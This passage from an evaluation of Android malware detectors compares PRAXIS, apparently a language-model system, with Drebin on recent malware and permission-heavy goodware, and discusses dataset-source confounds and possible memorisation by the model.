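| 163 malware, each from a different family | missed | 34 | 41 |
| 270 goodware with many sensitive permissions | wrongly flagged | 35 | 176 |

PRAXIS did much better on recent malware and on goodware with many permissions. It had no advantage on ordinary recent goodware, and the difference of seven apps on the 163 families could be due to chance.

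The recent test apps include 100 malware and 100 goodware apps for each year, but the malware came from MalwareBazaar and the goodware from AndroZoo. PRAXIS could not learn this difference from the test, but the difference may have affected the comparison. Drebin's F1 was 0.978 on validation apps from its training years and 0.826 on the recent apps. Drebin's training malware came from AndroZoo, so the drop may reflect the change of source as well as concept drift.

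A language model may already have learned from public reports that certain names belong to malware, and each of the 163 samples from different families had such a report. It might also associate old calls such as getDeviceId() with malware because articles about malware often mention them. Song and colleagues report only the overall rate of false alarms for the 270 goodware apps with many permissions. These apps date from 2015 to 2025, so comparing the rate between early and late years would be a simple first test for reliance on age.
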